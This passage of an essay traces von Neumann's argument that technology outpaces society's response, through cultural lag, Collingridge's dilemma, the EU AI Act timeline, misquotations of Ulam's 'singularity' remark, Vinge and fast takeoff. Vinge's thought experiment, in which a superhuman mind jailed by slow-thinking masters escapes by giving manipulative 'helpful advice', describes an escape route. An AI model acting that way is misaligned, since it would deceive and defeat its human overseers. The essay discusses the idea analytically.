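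American judges had responded early, but in the employers' favour. In 1841, when the country had only about 3,000 miles of railway, a court in South Carolina accepted the defence that a company owes an injured worker nothing if a fellow worker caused the accident. The first legal response to the new machinery came within about a decade and made injured workers worse off, so a long delay before a remedy does not always mean that society was slow to respond.

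Most of the causes Ogburn listed have little to do with reflexes. Many state legislatures met only every two years. Factory workers needed new laws, but society as a whole had to pass them, and the people who would bear the cost had more power than the workers. Ogburn also listed habit. A subway company tried to make passengers board through the end doors and leave through the centre ones, but gave up partly because so many people would have had to learn the new routine.

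Ogburn treated human nature as a separate problem. He thought people were biologically much as they had been in the last ice age, and the review *Social Change* describes the last part of his book as a discussion of whether culture had changed too fast for that unchanging nature. Von Neumann's premise combines the two problems. If people with the same biology have lived by the customs of both cave dwellers and factory workers, biology can't be what fixes how fast customs change.

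### Does technology always move first?

Critics accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only follow. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a history of his ideas, finds plenty of support for the charge in his writings, but also much evidence against it. Ogburn counted "social inventions" alongside mechanical ones. He and his colleague S. C. Gilfillan identified fifty, including passports, chain stores and basketball. They held that a social invention sometimes comes first and prompts a mechanical one. From the mid-1940s, Ogburn gave more weight to causes other than technology and described technology's influence as a matter of probability.

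The objection matters for von Neumann because he compares the speeds of technology and society as if they were independent. Governments, however, help set both. The American government paid for the atomic bomb and the ENIAC, and then had to work out how to live with the results. Where officials decide what to fund, their choices can slow a technology down as well as speed it up.

Other critics doubted that anyone could measure a lag. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds the hypothesis scientifically and theoretically unsound, citing faults that include biased selection and difficulty making the idea measurable. Brinkman and Brinkman, who think the idea useful, quote a complaint that a theory containing lags fits "virtually any configuration". The accident example has this weakness because its starting date is a judgment about when lawmakers should have acted. Someone who thinks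 1885 would have been soon enough gets a lag of thirty years instead of fifty.

According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the concept appealed to social scientists because it let them take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. It lost ground as progressive social theory declined, except for a brief revival with the arrival of atomic power. That revival may have made von Neumann's premise sound familiar to readers in 1955, but his essay doesn't mention Ogburn, so we can only guess whether it drew on his work.

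### Machines that finish before people understand them

The best case for a fixed human speed comes from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the idea that people can always step in because they built the machine. They may be able to understand everything it does but need longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it, in which case their criticism comes too late to matter.

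Wiener's example was a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it. At 100 km an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to start braking travels about 42 metres in that time. More practice or better laws won't shorten that distance by much.

He also saw that an off switch is not enough for control, because people also need timely information about when to use it. He compared the lack of this information to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but patients fall over because they can no longer sense where their limbs are. In his example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

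Machines that learn make this harder. In 1960, checkers programs could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of training, and some of their tactics surprised their opponents. Wiener expected the military to use learning machines in a "push-button war". Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring was slightly wrong, the machine might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend. As a remedy, he proposed that people's understanding of their machines should advance as fast as the machines' performance.

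The American trading firm Knight Capital had an accident of this kind on 1 August 2012, when faulty software made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened, but the firm had not set these messages up as alarms and nobody acted on them. The staff had the power to stop the software but did not have the information in a form they could use.

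But 45 minutes and six months are both long compared with human reaction times. Most of each delay came from the way people had arranged the flow of information, which they could have arranged better. People can also make slow decisions in advance. A stock exchange may debate for a year how far a price must fall before trading stops, and its computers can then apply the rule in a fraction of a second. The time that fresh human judgment takes stays fixed, but good preparation reduces how often anyone needs it. Preparation can't help with a danger that nobody foresaw, which is the kind von Neumann was writing about.

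Wiener knew von Neumann, and in the article he discusses von Neumann's theory of games, which he thought described real generals and chess players badly. He presents the point about speed as his own, and it follows directly from his work on feedback, so its similarity to the Fortune essay doesn't prove that he took it from there.

### Toffler and the limits of the individual

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that a person can absorb only so much change in a given time before falling ill or ceasing to cope. He thought Ogburn's theory was incomplete because it compared the rates of change in different parts of society. Toffler wanted a balance between the pace of change and "the limited pace of human response". The phrase is close to von Neumann's premise, but Ogburn was a more direct source for Toffler.

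Toffler's best evidence came from two American researchers, Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who assigned points to events that force people to readjust. The death of a husband or wife counted 100 and marriage 50. Rahe and his colleagues used the scale to score the recent lives of about 3,000 sailors on three Navy cruisers, then followed the ships' medical records during the voyage. By Toffler's account, the 10 percent of men who had been through the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent who had been through the least.

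The study has little to do with technology. Bereavement, divorce and prison earn the most points, and a widow in a village without electricity scores as high as one in New York. The link to illness is also weak. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed this research in Science in 1976 and found that the correlation was usually below 0.3, so differences in life events usually accounted for less than 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in illness.

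Toffler had stronger evidence from laboratory experiments on overload, in which people make more mistakes once signals arrive faster than they can sort them. These experiments show a limit on individuals, but a society can divide the work. One group of specialists can oversee drugs and another aircraft, and neither has to follow everything. A society reaches its own limit when it has to combine the specialists' knowledge in one decision, such as a law.

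### Knowing too late and acting too late

Even an institution that can respond quickly has to know what to respond to. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he argued that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. A technology is easy to change early on, but its effects appear only after people have deployed it widely and made it part of their businesses and daily lives.

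Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's cases. American companies began selling it in 1923, and carmakers then designed engines that depended on it. The United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. Ignorance explains only part of that delay, because several workers who made the additive died in 1924 and public health experts warned of wider poisoning the next year. The expense of giving up leaded petrol also discouraged action.

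Acceleration can worsen the dilemma by shortening the time regulators have to act. Suppose a product's harm becomes visible when it has one million users, and removing it becomes too expensive at 64 million, six doublings later. If the number of users doubles every year, regulators have six years to act. If it doubles every two months, they have only one year, although the warning also comes sooner. If the product is a chemical that causes cancer after twenty years, they have no time in either case.

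Collingridge's dilemma differs from von Neumann's argument because it doesn't depend on technology accelerating or on people being slow to respond. It could arise in a society whose technology had advanced at the same rate for centuries. Collingridge advised favoring technologies that are easy to correct, such as those that come in small units and take little time to build. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with newer concerns about accountability, which arise because somebody has to decide when a technology needs correcting. If Collingridge is right, response time depends partly on how a technology is designed, and engineers can shorten it before any danger appears.

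Legal scholars have concentrated on the second half of the dilemma. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert collected essays on what they called the pacing problem. Marchant gave two causes: lawmakers write many statutes as if technology would stand still, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to revise them.

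American email law is an example of both. Congress wrote the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, when storage was expensive and few people left messages on a server for long. The act let the police obtain email more than 180 days old without a warrant. By the 2000s, people kept years of correspondence online. In April 2016, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate, where a few senators could block it even though almost everybody wanted it, and its supporters had no way to overrule them. Slow understanding can't explain the failure, because the 419 representatives had already understood the problem and agreed on the answer.

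The same example shows why the gap between law and technology can look wider than it is. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution already protected email, and the big email companies then began to insist on warrants nationwide. Old law on fraud, negligence and searches applies to new technology from the first day, though it may apply badly, as negligence law did to factory accidents. A count of new statutes leaves out what courts and companies do in the meantime.

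In *Social Acceleration* (2005, in English 2013), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that parliaments need more time to hear the interests involved and build a majority as societies become more diverse and decisions reach further into the future. Democratic politics may therefore be getting slower while markets and technology speed up, so it falls behind them. Governments tend to react by moving decisions to ministries, courts and industry bodies, which can decide faster but are less directly accountable to voters.

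On Rosa's account, people could shorten the response time, but they would lose some of their democracy by doing so. His view is more pessimistic than von Neumann's in one way, because he thinks the response time is growing, while von Neumann assumed it was fixed. Rosa's evidence is mostly historical and theoretical, though, and nobody has a long record of how quickly parliaments dealt with comparable dangers. The resemblance to von Neumann does not show that Rosa, Marchant or Collingridge drew on him, since complaints that law lagged behind industry were common long before 1955.

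### The EU's AI Act from 2021 to 2028

A recent example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
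| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on a text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans begin, for example on social scoring | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| December 2027 | Duties due for high-risk uses such as hiring | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties due for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 87 |

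The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment moving them had entered into force. If the length of software task that AI can complete kept doubling every 197 days, the rate METR measured from 2019, it would double about twelve times between the proposal and December 2027.

Of the 79 months in that comparison, 40 come after the Act entered into force, so the total doesn't show that European lawmakers needed almost seven years to respond. Lawmakers chose to give companies and regulators time to prepare, then extended it, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Some governments and companies also argued that the duties would hurt European business. The extension therefore reflects a decision about costs to business as well as a limit on how fast the law could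 be put into practice.

The starting date is as doubtful as Ogburn's. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, but the dangers appeared earlier. Employers were already using software to sort applicants, and the Commission had published a white paper on AI in 2020. An earlier starting date would make the response look slower. But European laws on discrimination and data protection already covered some of the same harms.

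Lawmakers also changed the Act while debating it. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for such models to its version of the law in June 2023. The duties began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, much faster than 79 months, because a suitable bill was already before Parliament. New models still arrived faster than the law, since OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

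The 27 countries needed more than three years to write a broad and contested law, even though they widely agreed that they wanted one. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The same institutions can therefore work several times faster on a narrow question with a deadline, though here they used the speed to postpone the response.

### People also slow technology down

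The most serious reply to von Neumann is that the habits and institutions that slow society's response should slow technology too, because a machine changes little until people buy it, learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. On this view, technological change and society's adjustment to it are partly the same process, so one can't run far ahead of the other.

Ogburn had noticed this himself. He and Gilfillan found that inventions took a median of 33 years to get from the first idea to commercial readiness. Although he saw delay in changing the rules as a problem, he wrote in 1937 that the delay before an invention's full use was long enough "to permit time for study and planning".

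The British historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology usually date a period by what people invented in it, although most people at the time were using much older things. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is famous for its tanks, but it also took more than half a million horses. Around 2000, the world's factories were making more than twice as many bicycles as cars. Counting inventions therefore exaggerates how much new technology a society has to deal with at any moment.

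The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. A delay that long helps countries that adopt late, since they can learn from the pioneers' accidents and import safety rules along with the machines, while the pioneers have no earlier accidents to warn them.

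Comin and Hobijn also found that countries had adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This weakens the reply. If human slowness were a fixed limit on adoption, the delay should have stayed about the same, but it has shrunk, and so has the time it leaves for society to adjust. People who can learn to use machines faster than their grandparents did may also be able to revise their rules faster, but the adoption figures don't show whether they can.

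Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people and organisations coming to rely on those products. Inventing a method may take months, while reliance on the products may take decades to develop. Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

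Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals had installed a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its maker's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in one hospital system. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. They also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey shows that many people can try a tool without depending on it much, but it is too old to show how large that gap is today.

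The AI Futures Project, which had published a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied later that year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that adoption was already quick by historical standards. Doctors and lawyers had begun consulting chatbots without waiting for their hospital or law firm to approve them. This is a good point against any estimate based on official purchases. Factories had to be rebuilt to use electric motors, whereas people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own.

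In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything a capable person can, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal. Both sides accept that people's slowness in adopting AI limits its effects as long as people have to put it to use, and they disagree mostly about how long that will last.

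The reply fails for von Neumann's own examples. Slow adoption protects people from harms that grow with the number of users, such as traffic accidents or bad hiring software. But a new warhead doesn't need wide adoption to be dangerous. One government can build it, train a few crews and change the military balance while everybody else lives as before. The horses in Edgerton's example did not make a city within range of a bomber any safer. Slow adoption can even add to the danger if one attacker takes up a new technique in weeks while thousands of hospitals and town councils take years to protect themselves against it.

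### When people have responded quickly

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Five weeks later, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved more than 10% in five minutes. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it a month later with new privacy controls. The authority used a law that had applied since 2018, while the EU's AI Act was still being negotiated.

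Habits can change faster still. For decades, airlines had trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, because they usually wanted to land and bargain. On 11 September 2001, the first aircraft struck the World Trade Center at 8:46. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned from telephone calls what the hijackers were doing with the other planes, and at 9:57, 71 minutes after the first crash, they attacked the hijackers on their own plane. They died, but they kept the plane from reaching its target.

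The pandemic of 2020 changed working habits on a much larger scale. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans did about 7% of their paid working days at home in 2019 and about 60% in the spring of 2020. The tools for remote work had existed for years, but employers who had thought the change impractical made it in a few weeks. The share later settled at more than a quarter.

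These cases are a biased sample, just as Ogburn's were, since people remember quick responses because they are unusual. They also had advantages that many dangers don't offer and that an American factory worker in 1880 lacked. The harm was plain to see, somebody already had the authority or the means to act, and in most of them a mistaken response would have been easy to reverse.

Still, these examples refute the strict premise that society's speed of response is fixed. The time people need to respond varies from an hour to half a century, and most of the difference comes from information, interests and rules of procedure, all of which people can change. Von Neumann's argument can still hold on the weaker premise that response times don't keep falling as fast as new dangers multiply. To stay ahead, the SEC would have to keep halving its five weeks, like the locksmiths with their six months,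 and each cut would leave less time to hear from anyone who thought the rule was a mistake.

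## The "essential singularity" remark and how later writers used it

When writers on the future of technology quote von Neumann, they usually use a sentence that Stanislaw Ulam published in May 1958, fifteen months after his friend's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and about changes in the way people live. He wrote that this gives "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, and that beyond that point human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue". These writers rarely quote von Neumann on countermeasures or on the slowness of human habits.

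### The sentence in its paragraph

Ulam's paragraph starts with mathematics. Von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by its beauty, and he once worried aloud that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The sentence about a singularity follows and ends the paragraph.

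In that setting, the remark reads like a second example of the same worry. If technology changes the way people live, they may lose interest in what occupied von Neumann's generation, and pure mathematics would be one of the human affairs that could not continue. Nothing in Ulam's paragraph concerns weapons or thinking machines. But Ulam was recalling various conversations with his friend, and he may have put these two topics side by side only because both were about the future.

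The subject of the sentence is the conversation, so the words about a singularity could be von Neumann's, Ulam's summary of what von Neumann said, or Ulam's own comment. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting as "analytic continuation", a term from the same branch of mathematics as "essential singularity", so he may have chosen that phrase too. But he also recalls that von Neumann liked to comment on history "with a mathematician's formulation", often ironically, so the phrase may be von Neumann's and may have been partly a joke.

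The undated conversation could have taken place at any time in their 25-year friendship, from the early 1930s to 1957.

The archive of the Institute for Advanced Study holds Ulam's correspondence about the obituary with Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). On 30 December 1957, Ulam wrote that he was sending a first draft "written in haste" and asked what he should add or leave out. The draft already contains the singularity sentence exactly as published. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change a word.

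Ulam made changes anyway, replacing "analytic prolongation" with "analytic continuation" and adding a story about driving past Civil War battlefields with von Neumann. He did not change the singularity sentence, so its wording is his own and dates from within eleven months of von Neumann's death. The letters do not mention the conversation, and Oppenheimer's general praise does not confirm that it happened as Ulam described. Ulam knew of the Fortune essay, "Can We Survive Technology?", because the draft's bibliography lists it, but he didn't mention it when he described the conversation.

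A later account by Ulam might settle who said what. The most likely place for one is his autobiography, *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976), one of several later books listed in MacTutor's *Stanisław Ulam Books*. But writers who give a source for the remark cite the obituary, and if Ulam ever described the conversation again, they have not discussed his account.

### What the term means in mathematics

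A singularity of a function is a point where the function stops behaving regularly. One kind is a *pole*. The function 1/*z* has a pole at zero because its size grows without limit as *z* approaches zero from any direction. The hyperbolic growth curve *N* = 16/(16 − *t*), which reaches infinity in year 16, has a pole at *t* = 16.

The function *e*^(1/*z*) has an *essential singularity* at zero, and its behavior near zero depends on the direction from which *z* approaches. In the table, *z* is a complex number, which one can picture as a point on a plane. The number *i* is the square root of −1 and lies one unit above zero.

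| Approach to zero | Size of *e*^(1/*z*) at distance 0.1 | Size at distance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From the right (*z* = 0.1, then 0.01) | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| From the left (*z* = −0.1, then −0.01) | 0.000045 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| From above (*z* = 0.1*i*, then 0.01*i*) | 1 | 1 |

The function grows without limit as its input approaches zero from the right, and approaches zero as its input does so from the left. When the input approaches from above, the function's absolute value stays at 1 while its value circles the origin faster and faster. In any disc around zero, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number.

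Solving *e*^(1/*z*) = 5 shows this. The solutions are *z* = 1/(ln 5 + 2π*in*) for every whole number *n*, and they get closer to zero as *n* grows. The solution for *n* = 100 is about 0.0016 from zero, and the function equals −1,000 at another point less than 0.00002 away from that solution. Someone who knew the position to only four decimal places could not tell which of the two values to expect.

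If whoever chose the phrase meant it technically, it suggests that the future becomes impossible to predict more than that anything becomes infinitely fast. A mathematician who wanted to convey only infinite growth could have used "pole", and Ulam was writing for readers of the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, who knew the difference. This reading is conjecture, since neither man explained the phrase and "essential" may simply have meant "fundamental".

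The analogy is also loose, because the technical term alone does not determine what a person living before the event would see. History moves along a single line, from past to future, and functions with an essential singularity can behave very differently along such a line. If *t* is the time measured from the singular moment, then as that moment approaches, *e*^(1/*t*) shrinks smoothly to zero, while sin(1/*t*) swings between −1 and 1 ever more rapidly.

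According to *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the idea that affairs "could not continue" comes from complex analysis too. That seems doubtful, because *e*^(1/*z*) is regular on the other side of zero, and mathematicians can continue it there by going around the singular point, which people cannot do with a date.

### Vinge and superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, gave "singularity" its present meaning. At a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years (Vinge 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He wrote that he would be surprised if this intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biology.

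Vinge noted that animals adapt to most problems only as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He argued that minds able to do this faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals, and would create further minds even more quickly. He called this change a singularity because people's existing models of the world would stop working once it arrived.

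Vinge then introduced Ulam's sentence as evidence that a few people had seen it coming in the 1950s. He wrote that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann, but then said that von Neumann used the term "singularity" himself. He added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", not superhuman intellect. For Vinge, superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

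Vinge drew there on the biologist Gunther Stent, but the phrase recalls the Fortune essay, in which von Neumann wrote that the world could no longer absorb faster technology by spreading it over a larger area. Von Neumann saw the failure to absorb new technology as the danger itself, while Vinge saw it as what would remain if the singularity never came.

Part of von Neumann's argument reappears in Vinge's essay, though Vinge doesn't attribute it to him. To show why nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine, Vinge asks readers to imagine being imprisoned by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In the time a master takes to think for one minute, the prisoner has almost two years to plan. Vinge expected the prisoner to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This is an extreme case of the response-time problem, because the masters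 may be able to understand the trick, but only after the prisoner has used it.

Vinge's case that any of this will happen is weaker. He relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he admitted that estimates of the brain's computing power varied widely. Some people thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others implied a gap of up to ten billion. He thought that if the second group was right, hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress. That would bring a golden age but also an end to progress. If a singularity was possible, however, he considered it unavoidable, because rivals would each want the advantages of automation.

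Vinge later separated his idea from Ulam's more clearly. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) listed several things to compare with the singularity, including the notion that technical progress might become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid", for which he cited Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Vinge added the word "incomprehensibly". He also explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing there need become infinite.

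In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that the technological singularity isn't a mathematical one, since many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. The objection works against anyone who derives a singularity from an exponential curve, but it has less force against Vinge, who took the curve as a reason to expect superhuman minds and thought the break would come when they arrived.

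### How the words became von Neumann's

The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) contrasts an intuitive, linear view of history with an exponential one and cites von Neumann in support of the exponential view. Ulam's sentence describes accelerating progress but gives no formula. Kurzweil also shortened the sentence, keeping "progress of technology" but replacing Ulam's words about changes in the mode of human life with an ellipsis.

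The cut leaves technology as the only cause, although Ulam had named changes in people's lives as well. It also removes the word "which", turning a clause that described a conversation into a complete statement that somebody could have spoken. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) print the sentence with the same omission.

Other writers altered the remark further. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the quotation attributed to Kurzweil begins with "The history of technology" instead of technology's "ever accelerating progress", and ends with "cannot continue" instead of "could not". It then criticises von Neumann for overdramatising with the term "essential singularity", which may have been Ulam's. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, the blogger Smith discusses a Forbes article that repaired the grammar in another way, changing "which gives" to "give".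 The article dated the remark to 1958 and credited it to von Neumann, who, as Smith points out, had died the year before.

Sources differ on the date as well as the wording. Computerwoche dates von Neumann's conversation to 1958. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) dates the report of the remark to 1957, and an archived encyclopedia entry, *Technological singularity*, dates his coining of the term to the mid-1950s. The mid-1950s date is possible, but Ulam's text doesn't support it over 1945 or 1950.

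The most important change in later versions is that von Neumann sounds more certain. Ulam wrote of "the appearance of approaching" a singularity, and an appearance can be false. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of one. In the Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, he warns of an "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole. Ulam doesn't mention an event horizon.

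Some writers have been more careful. Walsh quoted the sentence in full and put "with John von Neumann" in square brackets, marking it as an insertion. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) credits the words to Ulam. Accuracy has followed no clear trend, and it still varies between two works from 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* treats the story as part of "Singularitarian lore" and reports only that von Neumann "is said to have noted" it. *The Singularity Warfare* restores the missing words about human life, but it presents Ulam as recounting what von Neumann "had remarked" and misdates Vinge's 1993 essay to 1983.

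### Who deserves the credit?

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, whom Kurzweil thanks as an expert reader on the singularity, complained that people often deny Vinge his priority by citing von Neumann's conversation with Ulam. *Terrible Angels* (Broderick, 2012), his essay on the singularity in science fiction, gives the philosopher David Chalmers as an example.

The complaint is wrong about the word, because Ulam had printed "singularity" in connection with technological progress twenty-five years before Vinge first used it in a magazine article in 1983. But Ulam's sentence does not depend on superhuman intelligence, which is what most people now mean by the term, so the complaint is right about the idea. The British statistician I. J. Good had discussed superhuman intelligence before Vinge, describing an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Vinge quotes him at length.

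Vinge may not have taken the word from Ulam. His early comparison was with a black hole, and according to Reason (2007), he likened the future to what lies behind an event horizon, where outside observers can't see. Physicists were using "singularity" for the centre of a black hole well before 1983. In his 1993 essay, Vinge sets out his own idea first and then cites Ulam's sentence as a precedent. So quite possibly von Neumann did not start this line of thought, and later writers came to treat him as a predecessor.

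### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007, people were using "singularity" to mean several incompatible things. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, sorted these meanings into three schools in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) blog. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
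|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can predict when inventions will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The process runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

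Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its present pace even after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

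His division helps to show how little Ulam's sentence claims. The part about ever accelerating progress belongs with the core of Accelerating Change. The part about human affairs resembles the Event Horizon, but it doesn't attribute the break to smarter minds. Because the sentence contains none of the strong claims, Kurzweil and Vinge could both quote it in support of theories that contradict each other.

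Yudkowsky did not mention von Neumann. He wrote that Vinge "coined the word", but Ulam had already used it in his obituary of von Neumann, although Vinge did give it the meaning Yudkowsky had in mind. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, lists the same three schools and notes that the site concentrates on the third.

None of the schools includes the 1955 argument. Their six claims describe what technology or intelligence will do and don't address how fast society responds. Toffler, whose main concern was how much change people can absorb, is listed under Accelerating Change only with a question mark. The Intelligence Explosion school comes closest, because Yudkowsky expected technological progress to move to the time scale of transistors "rather than human neurons", and von Neumann had said that human reaction times set most time scales. If that limit no longer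 applies to machines but still applies to the people who oversee them, von Neumann's argument becomes stronger, but Yudkowsky's post doesn't draw that conclusion.

### What readers of the remark miss

The writers above either introduce von Neumann with Ulam's sentence or don't introduce him at all, and none of them mentions the Fortune essay at that point. A dozen or so works can't show how often people cite the essay in general, and it does have readers, among them Morson and Schapiro in 2015 and Ellenberg in 2025. But writers on the singularity seem to have based their picture of von Neumann almost entirely on Ulam's recollection of one conversation, although von Neumann's own essay on a closely related subject was in print.

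The sentence was easier for later writers to use than the essay's argument. It is short, contains a striking technical term, and leaves the cause and the date open, so they could supply their own. *Data Science at the Singularity* concedes that if the phrasing had been less dramatic, "we would not be discussing it today". The essay's argument takes several steps and depends on the size of the earth and the organisation of states in 1955, so it is harder to use as an epigraph.

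The two texts also have different practical implications. The sentence describes a future moment after which present knowledge is useless, which gives no reason to prepare one response instead of another. In the essay, the crisis has already begun, people can still act, and von Neumann puts his hope in a long run of small decisions. Someone who knows only the sentence will tend to ask when the singularity is due, while a reader of the essay will ask which dangers are arriving now and how long a countermeasure to each would take.

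Recent usage has moved away from both. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no singular point. Altman uses the word to mean little more than very rapid progress. This is roughly the "normal progress" that Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind and that Vinge himself found insufficient.

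*Data Science at the Singularity* comes closest to addressing the neglected argument, apparently without meaning to. It disputes the remark partly on the grounds that von Neumann's fears have not come true, because diplomacy has slowed the development of nuclear weapons through test bans and sanctions on countries such as North Korea. This doesn't answer Ulam's sentence, which doesn't mention weapons, but it is a serious reply to the Fortune essay, where von Neumann doubted that nations could control dangerous technology before they had settled their disputes.

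## Fast takeoff: when machines do the inventing

In 1955, people did both the inventing and the responding, so the habits that delayed a countermeasure also delayed the next weapon. Later writers on AI suppose that machines will take over research, so human reaction times will no longer limit new technology, while voters, ministers and diplomats will go on deciding at about the speed they do now. These writers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it *takeoff*, and describe it as fast or slow by how long it takes.

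Von Neumann's problem can get worse if machines speed up research but governments still take as long to agree. Suppose a new danger appears every two years and the response takes five: four for engineers to develop a countermeasure and one for governments to agree on using it. On average, 2.5 dangers are unanswered at any time. If machines speed up all research tenfold, a new danger appears about every ten weeks (0.2 years). The engineering takes 0.4 years, but governments still need one year, so the response takes 1.4 years. The average number of unanswered dangers rises to 1.4/0.2, or seven.

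In general, if *T* is the engineering time, *P* the political time, *I* the interval between dangers and *s* the speed-up, the average number of unanswered dangers is

(*T*/*s* + *P*) / (*I*/*s*) = *T*/*I* + *sP*/*I*

The formula assumes that machines help with countermeasures as much as with weapons, so the engineering part is the same at any speed. The political part still grows in proportion to the speed-up, and a year of negotiation that did little harm at the old pace eventually makes up most of the total.

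### Good's argument from machines that design machines

I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, was writing about such machines within a few years of von Neumann's death. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. He gave the argument its usual form in talks in 1962 and 1963. According to the note quoted in *Good 1964*, he turned the talks into a paper and amended it in May 1964. In that paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned as follows.

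1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
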